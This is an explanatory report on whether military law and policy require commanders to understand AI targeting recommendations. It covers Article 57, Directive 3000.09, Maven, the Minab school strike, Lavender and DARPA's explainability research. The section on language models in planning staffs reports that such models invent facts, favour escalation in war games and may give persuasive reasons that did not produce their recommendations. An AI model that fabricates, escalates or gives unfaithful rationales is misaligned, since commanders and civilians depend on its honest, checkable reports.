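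404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a US Department of Energy presentation that it interprets as a plan for AI to replace people in nuclear plants. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) summarises the more common view under the heading "AI won't take control". Without operators to read the AI's explanations, a plant would have to base its whole safety case on tests and independent limits. The three nuclear regulators do not think AI testing is yet good enough for that in a system that can release radiation.

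## Finding what military rules require commanders to understand

An armed force has no outside regulator to license its AI systems. It reviews its own weapons, trains the officers who use them and usually investigates its own mistakes. The treaties that bind it predate machine learning and do not mention explainability, so lawyers have to infer from general duties what a commander needs to know. Several recent military policies do mention it, but most do not specify who has to understand what.

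### Duties in the law of armed conflict

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, they must call off the attack. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether a house or a school is in military use, they must presume that it is not.

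Many countries take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. An officer with a day to study a building must therefore do more than an officer whose troops are under fire.

Article 36 requires a country that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If the weapon uses a neural network, the country's lawyers need test results from conditions like those in which the force will use it, because they can't make this determination by reading the network's parameters. They may need new results after engineers retrain the model. The treaty does not require countries to publish these reviews, and no international body checks them.

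Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is a poor basis for requiring her to understand her AI systems, because software cannot commit a crime. If a faulty recommendation leads an honest crew to bomb a school, there may be no subordinate's crime for her to answer for, although her country is still responsible for unlawful acts by its forces. The doctrine applies more easily to the people who use the system. A commander who learns that her staff recklessly approve strikes without checking them, and does nothing, may be liable for the crimes that result.

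### From a duty to verify to a duty to understand

Article 57 is a better starting point for a legal duty to understand an AI system:

1. Anyone who decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
2. If an AI system identified the target, she cannot verify it without judging how far to trust the system's output.
3. She cannot judge this without understanding how the system reached the output.
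4. It is feasible to give her that understanding.
5. Therefore she must understand how the system reached its output before she attacks.

The usual reply rejects premise 3. Pilots fire guided missiles without knowing how the guidance software works, but they know from tests how often the missiles hit and in what conditions they tend to miss. On this view, an officer using an AI system likewise needs only to know that it is reliable within set limits, such as terrain, weather and type of target, and to stay within them.

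Premise 4 also looks doubtful for a black-box model that its own engineers cannot explain. But Article 57 covers the choice of weapons and methods as well as targets, so using a more understandable system may have been feasible.

The reply works well for the missile because somebody has already chosen the target. It works less well for software that finds targets, because, as with control-room alarms, the share of its suggestions that are right depends on how common real targets are. Suppose software flags 90 percent of military buildings and wrongly flags 10 percent of civilian ones. Its results for 1,000 buildings would be:

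| Area | Military buildings | Military buildings flagged | Civilian buildings flagged | Share of flagged buildings that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot district | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Town near the front | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Distant city | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The software works equally well in all three places, but an officer who knows only that it is "90 percent accurate" could approve a list of buildings in the city without realizing that 11 of every 12 on the list are civilian.

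Knowing the software's reliability is therefore useful only if the officer also knows how common real targets are. Even then, an officer given a figure of 50 percent still has most of the verifying to do. She needs evidence about this particular building, which can come from an explanation that identifies the image or report behind the recommendation, or from a source the software never used. Article 57 does not favour either.

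The law probably requires a commander to understand what the system does, where it fails and how strong its output is as evidence. It does not create a general duty to obtain the model's reasons, but the argument for requiring them succeeds when the commander has no independent evidence and could feasibly find out what the recommendation was based on.

### The wording of military policies

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "traceable", covers all the department's AI and requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also calls for auditable methods and documentation. But it doesn't define "relevant" or "appropriate", so the department could argue that it complies when engineers and testers understand a system but the commander knows very little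 about it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, more specifically requires designers to choose technology and data that are open to inspection and audit and "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the harm a mistaken attack could do. Under this wording, personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the weapon does not have to generate explanations of its outputs for them.

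The directive also requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. In the terms used for lending, this is a global explanation, which a commander can receive months before using the weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. At the second review, the officials must verify that the training is adequate. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The duties to use explainable technology, train commanders and carry out a legal review still apply after a waiver, because they are in other parts of the directive.

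Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision that would require the department to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver and give the reason and expected duration.

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A commander can therefore comply without learning why the weapon picked a particular target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition,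 and that US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The principle does not specify who should be able to understand them. The strategy leaves verification to NATO, its members or both.

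The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements the ministry's principle that AI systems "and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Designers must build in ways to achieve this understanding. Because it mentions outputs, the British text is the best basis for demanding a local explanation, although "relevant individuals" is as open to interpretation as the American wording.

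The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and more than 50 countries have endorsed, states most clearly who should understand military AI. It calls for people who use these systems, or approve their use, to be trained so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" and are less prone to automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it sets up no body to check whether countries comply.

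| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | Who checks | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, its development and its operation | The department's AI office | No clause, but the department can change its own policy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators, commanders and "relevant personnel" | A weapon's functions and limits, technologies and data sources | Three senior officials, for most autonomous weapons | For the senior reviews, in urgent military need |
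| NATO principle | Not stated | AI applications | NATO, its members or both | Not needed, because the principle is not binding |
| JSP 936 | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs | Responsible AI officers inside the ministry | The ministry can change its own policy |
| Political Declaration | People who use military AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations | Each country for itself | Not needed, because the declaration is not binding |

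Civilian law does little to fill the gaps, and the EU AI Act does not cover purely military systems at all.

### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon can still be semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets and shows them to an operator, who selects which to attack.

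The directive applies only to weapon systems. Software that sends targets directly to a particular weapon may count as part of that weapon, but a decision-support system that supplies target lists to a whole headquarters probably does not.

| Rule | Weapon that selects targets | Weapon that suggests targets to its operator | Separate decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Usually | No | No |
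| The directive's explainability and training duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| The department's 2020 principles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 36 review | Yes | Yes | Unclear, depending on whether it is a "means or method of warfare" |
| Article 57 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the people who plan or decide on the attack |

The table includes the word "usually" because the senior review has exceptions, mainly for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons and other equipment.

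A weapon's category depends on both what it can do and how the military means to use it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. That would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice, so it would need no senior review unless the department also intended it to have an autonomous mode.

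Even an operator's selection can become out of date. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a specific tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive is unclear on whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they do, the officer who approved the attack must have known beforehand how the software would identify those tanks.

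The directive leaves a larger gap for software used at headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security also finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the question has become more pressing since the Pentagon used AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

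CSIS's proposal makes sense for software that ranks buildings for attack, because a mistake there can kill as many people as a mistake in a missile. The definition would need a limit, though, because weather forecasts and maps also contribute to strikes, and three senior officials cannot review every program that a headquarters uses.

### US policy in late 2026

The 2023 directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

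The updated directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's policy that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. None of these properties requires anyone to know why the system gave a particular output, and the memorandum does not mention explainability or traceability. The Pentagon could therefore keep or remove the directive's phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" without contradicting the memorandum. The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

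The US had no ban on autonomous weapons before the new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit them.

The military's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office. The strategy also allows officials to waive requirements that are not in statute. The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are departmental policy, not statute, so this power could matter more than the directive's own waiver clause.

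GAO's findings also cast doubt on whether the department is checking the existing principles thoroughly. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished by April. The department had aimed to complete 76 percent of them by the end of fiscal year 2025 and had completed about 55 percent. It also had no measure of whether the finished tasks had made its AI systems more trustworthy.

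GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition. In four cases, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Although ten projects are too few to represent the 378 the department had reported by February, they show that a principle covering all military AI may never become a requirement that engineers can test.

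Congress may write some rules into law. A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The Geneva talks and the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. More recent drafts have centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

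The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. It was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Just Security wrote in July that disagreement over how to define these weapons was one reason the talks had made only modest progress. The UN had aimed for a binding treaty by 2026.

The General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025, each with more than 150 votes in favour. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution. These resolutions do not bind countries, and like the Geneva talks they are about weapons that select targets. A separate resolution from December 2024 covers all AI in the military domain, so it extends to decision-support systems. It affirms that international law applies to such systems but does not require anyone to explain their outputs.

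### Testing the rules on one approved target

Suppose the officer from the first section has two hours to decide whether to strike a house. As before, the decision-support system at her headquarters ranked the house first because of an old list, but her screen shows night-time traffic as the reason.

If the commander serves in the US military, Directive 3000.09 probably does not apply, because the ranking software is not part of a weapon. If the same software ran on an armed drone's control screen, the drone would be semi-autonomous. The commander would be entitled to training on its limits, but senior officials would not have had to review it. The Defense Department's "traceable" principle applies in both cases, and the department could argue that it complied because an engineer understood the ranking.

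A British officer could cite the principle that relevant individuals must understand a system's outputs. She is surely one of them, and a false explanation does not give her that understanding. Under the Political Declaration, either officer should have been trained to know that the system sometimes relies on old lists, but neither the Declaration nor the British principle expressly entitles an officer to learn that it did so in a particular case.

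Article 57 gives the people in the house more protection. The building is a home, so if the commander is in doubt, she must presume it is civilian. The traffic could come from a bakery or a taxi driver, and she has two hours to ask for new images and find out how old the information is. If nobody can tell her what the ranking was based on, she may still legally use it as a lead, but she needs other evidence before treating the house as a military target.

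If she had 40 seconds, she could feasibly do much less. But Article 57 also binds the people who planned the attack, and they may have set that time limit weeks earlier. Unless the enemy's actions forced them to work that fast, they could feasibly have sent her fewer targets and given her more time for each.

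## Giving a commander usable grounds for an AI recommendation

An officer who decides on a strike rarely sees the data behind it. The recommendation reaches her through a model and several people, each of whom shortens it for the next. What they leave out largely determines how much she can verify.

### From the sensor to the order

Suppose a drone films six trucks driving close together at dusk. A model flags them as a military convoy with a score of 0.62 out of 1. An analyst watches the video and writes "probable military convoy". A legal adviser reads this and advises that a military convoy is a lawful target. The commander's screen shows "military convoy, legal review complete".

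A doubtful guess that the trucks were military is now being treated as fact, though nobody lied. The lawyer had no way to check the guess, and the commander may take the lawyer's approval as evidence that it is correct.

| Stage | What people there can check | What the next person often does not get | Record an inquiry needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Time, place, weather and whether the camera works | Gaps in the video and poor visibility | Original video with times and locations |
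| Model output | Test results and the score | Other readings the model scored almost as high | Model version, score and cut-off |
| Analyst | The video and other intelligence | Doubts, and sources nobody consulted | Notes, sources used and time spent |
| Legal adviser | Whether the stated facts would make the strike lawful | The assumptions behind the advice | The advice, with those assumptions |
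| Commander | Whether the evidence is good enough, and whether she can wait | Her reasons, if she gives them aloud | What her screen showed, her reasons and the time of the order |

The commander's screen is the easiest of these to lose because the display updates as new data arrive, so the force should save a copy when she gives the order. It also needs to keep the flags that analysts dismissed, because without them nobody can work out how often the model is wrong.

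### What one flag is worth

Suppose the area contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 500 are military. The model flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

right flags = 0.90 × 500 = 450

wrong flags = 0.01 × 99,500 = 995

share of flags that are right = 450 / (450 + 995) = 31%

The commander may get the explanation "movement matches a convoy". This explanation could be entirely faithful to the model and still omit the 31 percent, because it may be equally true of all 1,445 flagged vehicles, including those of farmers who drive to market together.

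The commander therefore needs the error rate for this place and time. If market day raises the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 1 to 3 percent, the system wrongly flags 2,985 of them, and only 13 percent of all its flags are correct. Real systems vary at least as much. According to Military Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven, the main US targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. The software has probably improved since then.

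An enemy can also raise the error rate on purpose. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test in which eight Marines evaded software trained to detect Marines. Some did somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree.

To estimate the local rate, analysts can investigate a random sample of recent flags. If 31 of 100 turn out to be military, the true share is probably between 22 and 40 percent. That range is wide, but it is low enough that no one should treat a flag as proof.

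The source and age of the data matter because a second source can greatly change how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose 60 percent of the correctly flagged military vehicles use a certain kind of radio, as do 2 percent of the wrongly flagged civilian ones. Among the flagged vehicles with that radio, 270 are military and about 20 are civilian, so 93 percent of those flags are right. A second model watching the same video would help the commander much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. But if she waits for a radio signal before acting, she will miss the 180 correctly flagged military vehicles that never send one.

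Finally, she needs to know about signs of civilian use, and whether anyone looked for them. "No passengers seen" means little if the video was too dark to show passengers. A usable summary might read:

> Six trucks, possibly military, are on the northern road. Of 100 recent flags checked in this district, 31 were military. The only source is drone video from 14 minutes ago. The movement also fits market traffic. It is too dark to see markings or passengers. Another drone can arrive in 12 minutes.

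The commander can read this in about 20 seconds, and it gives her something to do other than approve or refuse.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded research on better AI explanations through a programme it planned in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, gives the programme's aim as helping users understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems.

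*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) divides the work into building more explainable models, designing ways to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning's 2016 briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set test problems in data analysis, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a model's finds to pass on, and in autonomy, such as an operator reviewing what a drone did on a simulated mission. Gunning's 2017 programme update lists questions that a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails and how to correct an error.

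The research teams compared people who had explanations with people who did not. In a retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance mainly on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. However, the effort of reading an explanation could make people perform worse. An officer with 40 seconds to decide has a hard task and little attention to spare, so it is unclear from the programme's results whether giving her more to read would help.

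### Experiments on AI advice in identifying aircraft

A statement of how well a system has performed in tests takes much less time to read. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether such statements affect people's decisions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with at most ten seconds to look. Participants then got advice, without reasons, from an AI or a human analyst described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

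People who knew least about AI switched to its answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates measure reliance rather than error, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so switching was often correct.

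*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The paper looked at trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer and the picture contained enough detail to check.

| Share of those trials | Cadets | Public |
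|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were much better at resisting wrong advice. But the table understates how often both groups made each kind of mistake, because each percentage is a share of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after statistical adjustment. Judging by those figures, the cadets rejected right advice roughly four times in five, so some of their resistance to wrong advice may be reluctance to change an answer.

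More encouragingly, cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent) as when it was not (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. One sentence about testing affected how future officers used the advice. A false sentence would presumably have had the same effect, so someone has to verify the claim.

The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, and no lives depended on their survey answers. Kahn and colleagues also cite opinion studies by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that people in the US military trust AI but hold conservative views about how to use it. Kahn and colleagues describe their own study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so little is known about how well serving officers catch a system's errors.

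In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and accounts disagree about the role of the ship's combat system. Crootof blames automation bias, writing that the system labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigators could at least establish that the airliner was climbing, not descending as crew members had reported, because the ship's computers had recorded the climb.

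### Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone, satellite and radar data with intelligence reports on one screen and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people using it could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

US forces began using Project Maven's detection software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*. The military first publicly linked the software to particular strikes in 2024. It later admitted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, Airwars reports. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Senior officials said Maven helped choose weapons as well as targets, according to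 Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but even with a perfect explanation of how it did so, the commander would not have known who was inside.

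Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the software was introduced. This undermines the claim that AI made targeting more precise, but it does not show that AI caused the increase. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, and it keeps secret how many strikes the software supported.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. More than 150 civilians died, most of them children, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late September, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

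The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military's images were seven years old. An optional check of the intelligence behind a target might have caught the mistake, but it is unclear whether anyone requested one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that later reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos.

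If an officer had asked why the site was on the list, a faithful answer would have been that the database recorded it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. She would have learned more from the date of the last image. But CNN's sources said that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

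This is strong evidence against relying on information alone. A platform could instead block a target from being sent forward until someone adds a recent image, or require an officer who overrides an alert to sign for the override and give a reason.

Sources disagree about how much AI is to blame. Former officials told Semafor that people had failed to update the data. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's inquiry also identified shortened timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Both accounts can be true, because software that produces targets faster leaves less time to find an old error. Crootof faults the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was part of it, and this view seems the most convincing.

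According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Pentagon had run a programme to map where civilians were before an attack, but ended it in 2025. Since the strike, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*). An automatic comparison with public maps might well have flagged the school, but such comparisons will miss some schools, so commanders also need to know their error rate.

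### Disputed reports on Israeli software

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. One, the Gospel, lists buildings to attack. Another, Lavender, rates people by their suspected links to armed groups.

Most of the dispute is about Lavender. +972 Magazine and Local Call based their reports on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, summarises the main claims: Lavender's list reached 37,000 people at one point, the army knew the software was only 90 percent accurate, and officers often spent seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

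| Point | Officers' accounts | Army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people and generates targets | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Human review | Often seconds per name | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Purpose | Killing suspected militants in large numbers, often at home | Strikes only on military targets, and no policy of mass killing |

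The army's description of the database comes from Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), and its statement about independent examinations comes from The Conversation. NZ Herald later reported that Lavender gives each person a percentage score, which sounds like more than a database. But Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if the reviews were that short, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts.

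The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret even if it is correct. If it means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 were not. If it means that the software classified nine in ten of Gaza's residents correctly, the list could have contained far more mistakes.

A score gives an officer no grounds for accepting a recommendation, because it is itself the system's output. Confirming that a person is male barely tests whether he is a fighter. If Lavender really is only a database, the army could show officers the underlying reports and their dates, which would be better grounds than a score.

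### Language models in planning staffs

In 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, which uses AI agents to help military staffs write and test plans. By 2026, language models were being used in war. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. No public evidence shows whether the school was among them.

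A language model can write a persuasive case for any recommendation, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. Crootof adds that language models invent facts, tend to favour escalation in war games, and may make it easier for officers to hand over decisions that trouble them.

A planning staff can reduce the risk by accepting only reasons that someone can check. Suppose a model recommends the southern route because the northern bridge cannot carry a 60-ton tank. An engineer can look up the bridge's load limit, but nobody can check a reason like "greater operational flexibility". The staff should also write at least one plan without the model, because a commander who chooses among three plans from the same model cannot see what is missing from all three.

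According to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Crootof argues that private companies should not have to provide this kind of check, and the dispute illustrates how weak it is.

### Nuclear command

Nuclear-armed states have promised human control over nuclear weapons, but they have not promised that the software involved will be explainable. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

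A leader could keep these promises without knowing why a warning system had raised an alarm. The American wording is somewhat stronger than the others because it also covers the information that reaches the president, but a person who merely passes on a computer's warning might satisfy it. A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which may leave a president less than ten minutes to decide.

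In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because the system was new, a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He did not know that sunlight reflected off clouds had fooled the satellites. A promise to give leaders information like Petrov's would be more useful, and easier to keep, than a promise to explain the software.

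### Whether speed saves lives

The case for faster targeting is strong when the threat is already on its way. If a missile will hit a ship in 30 seconds, a commander who stops to read an explanation may lose the crew. A rocket launcher that has just fired on a town may move and fire again within minutes.

Critics reply that approval is meaningless when nobody has time to refuse. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

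The critics are right about targets that don't move, where a shorter review mostly saves on staff. A building will usually still be there the next day, and the planners in the Iran war had drawn up target lists in advance. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, which 14 teams working in shifts could finish in a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in under six hours.

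Careful checking may not make a force less effective. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of them succeeded. Better planning could explain both trends, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that every check reduces military success.

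Faster software could give analysts more time per target if commanders kept the number of targets the same. In Iran, US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Much of the time saved evidently went into more strikes.

### What explanation demands have changed

No armed force is publicly known to have cancelled a system because nobody could explain its outputs.

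| System | Effect of explanation demands | Main limit on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Little visible effect | Commanders' approval and partly optional checks |
| Israeli targeting software | No known effect | The army's own procedures |
| US autonomous weapons | Some limits, through rules on explainable technology and training | Senior review, which the Pentagon can waive |
| Language models in planning | No known effect | Staff review and suppliers' terms |
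| Nuclear launch decisions | None | Promises of human control |

The companies that have objected to military uses of AI did so for reasons other than explainability. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after protests about its involvement in AI targeting, and Anthropic objected over reliability.
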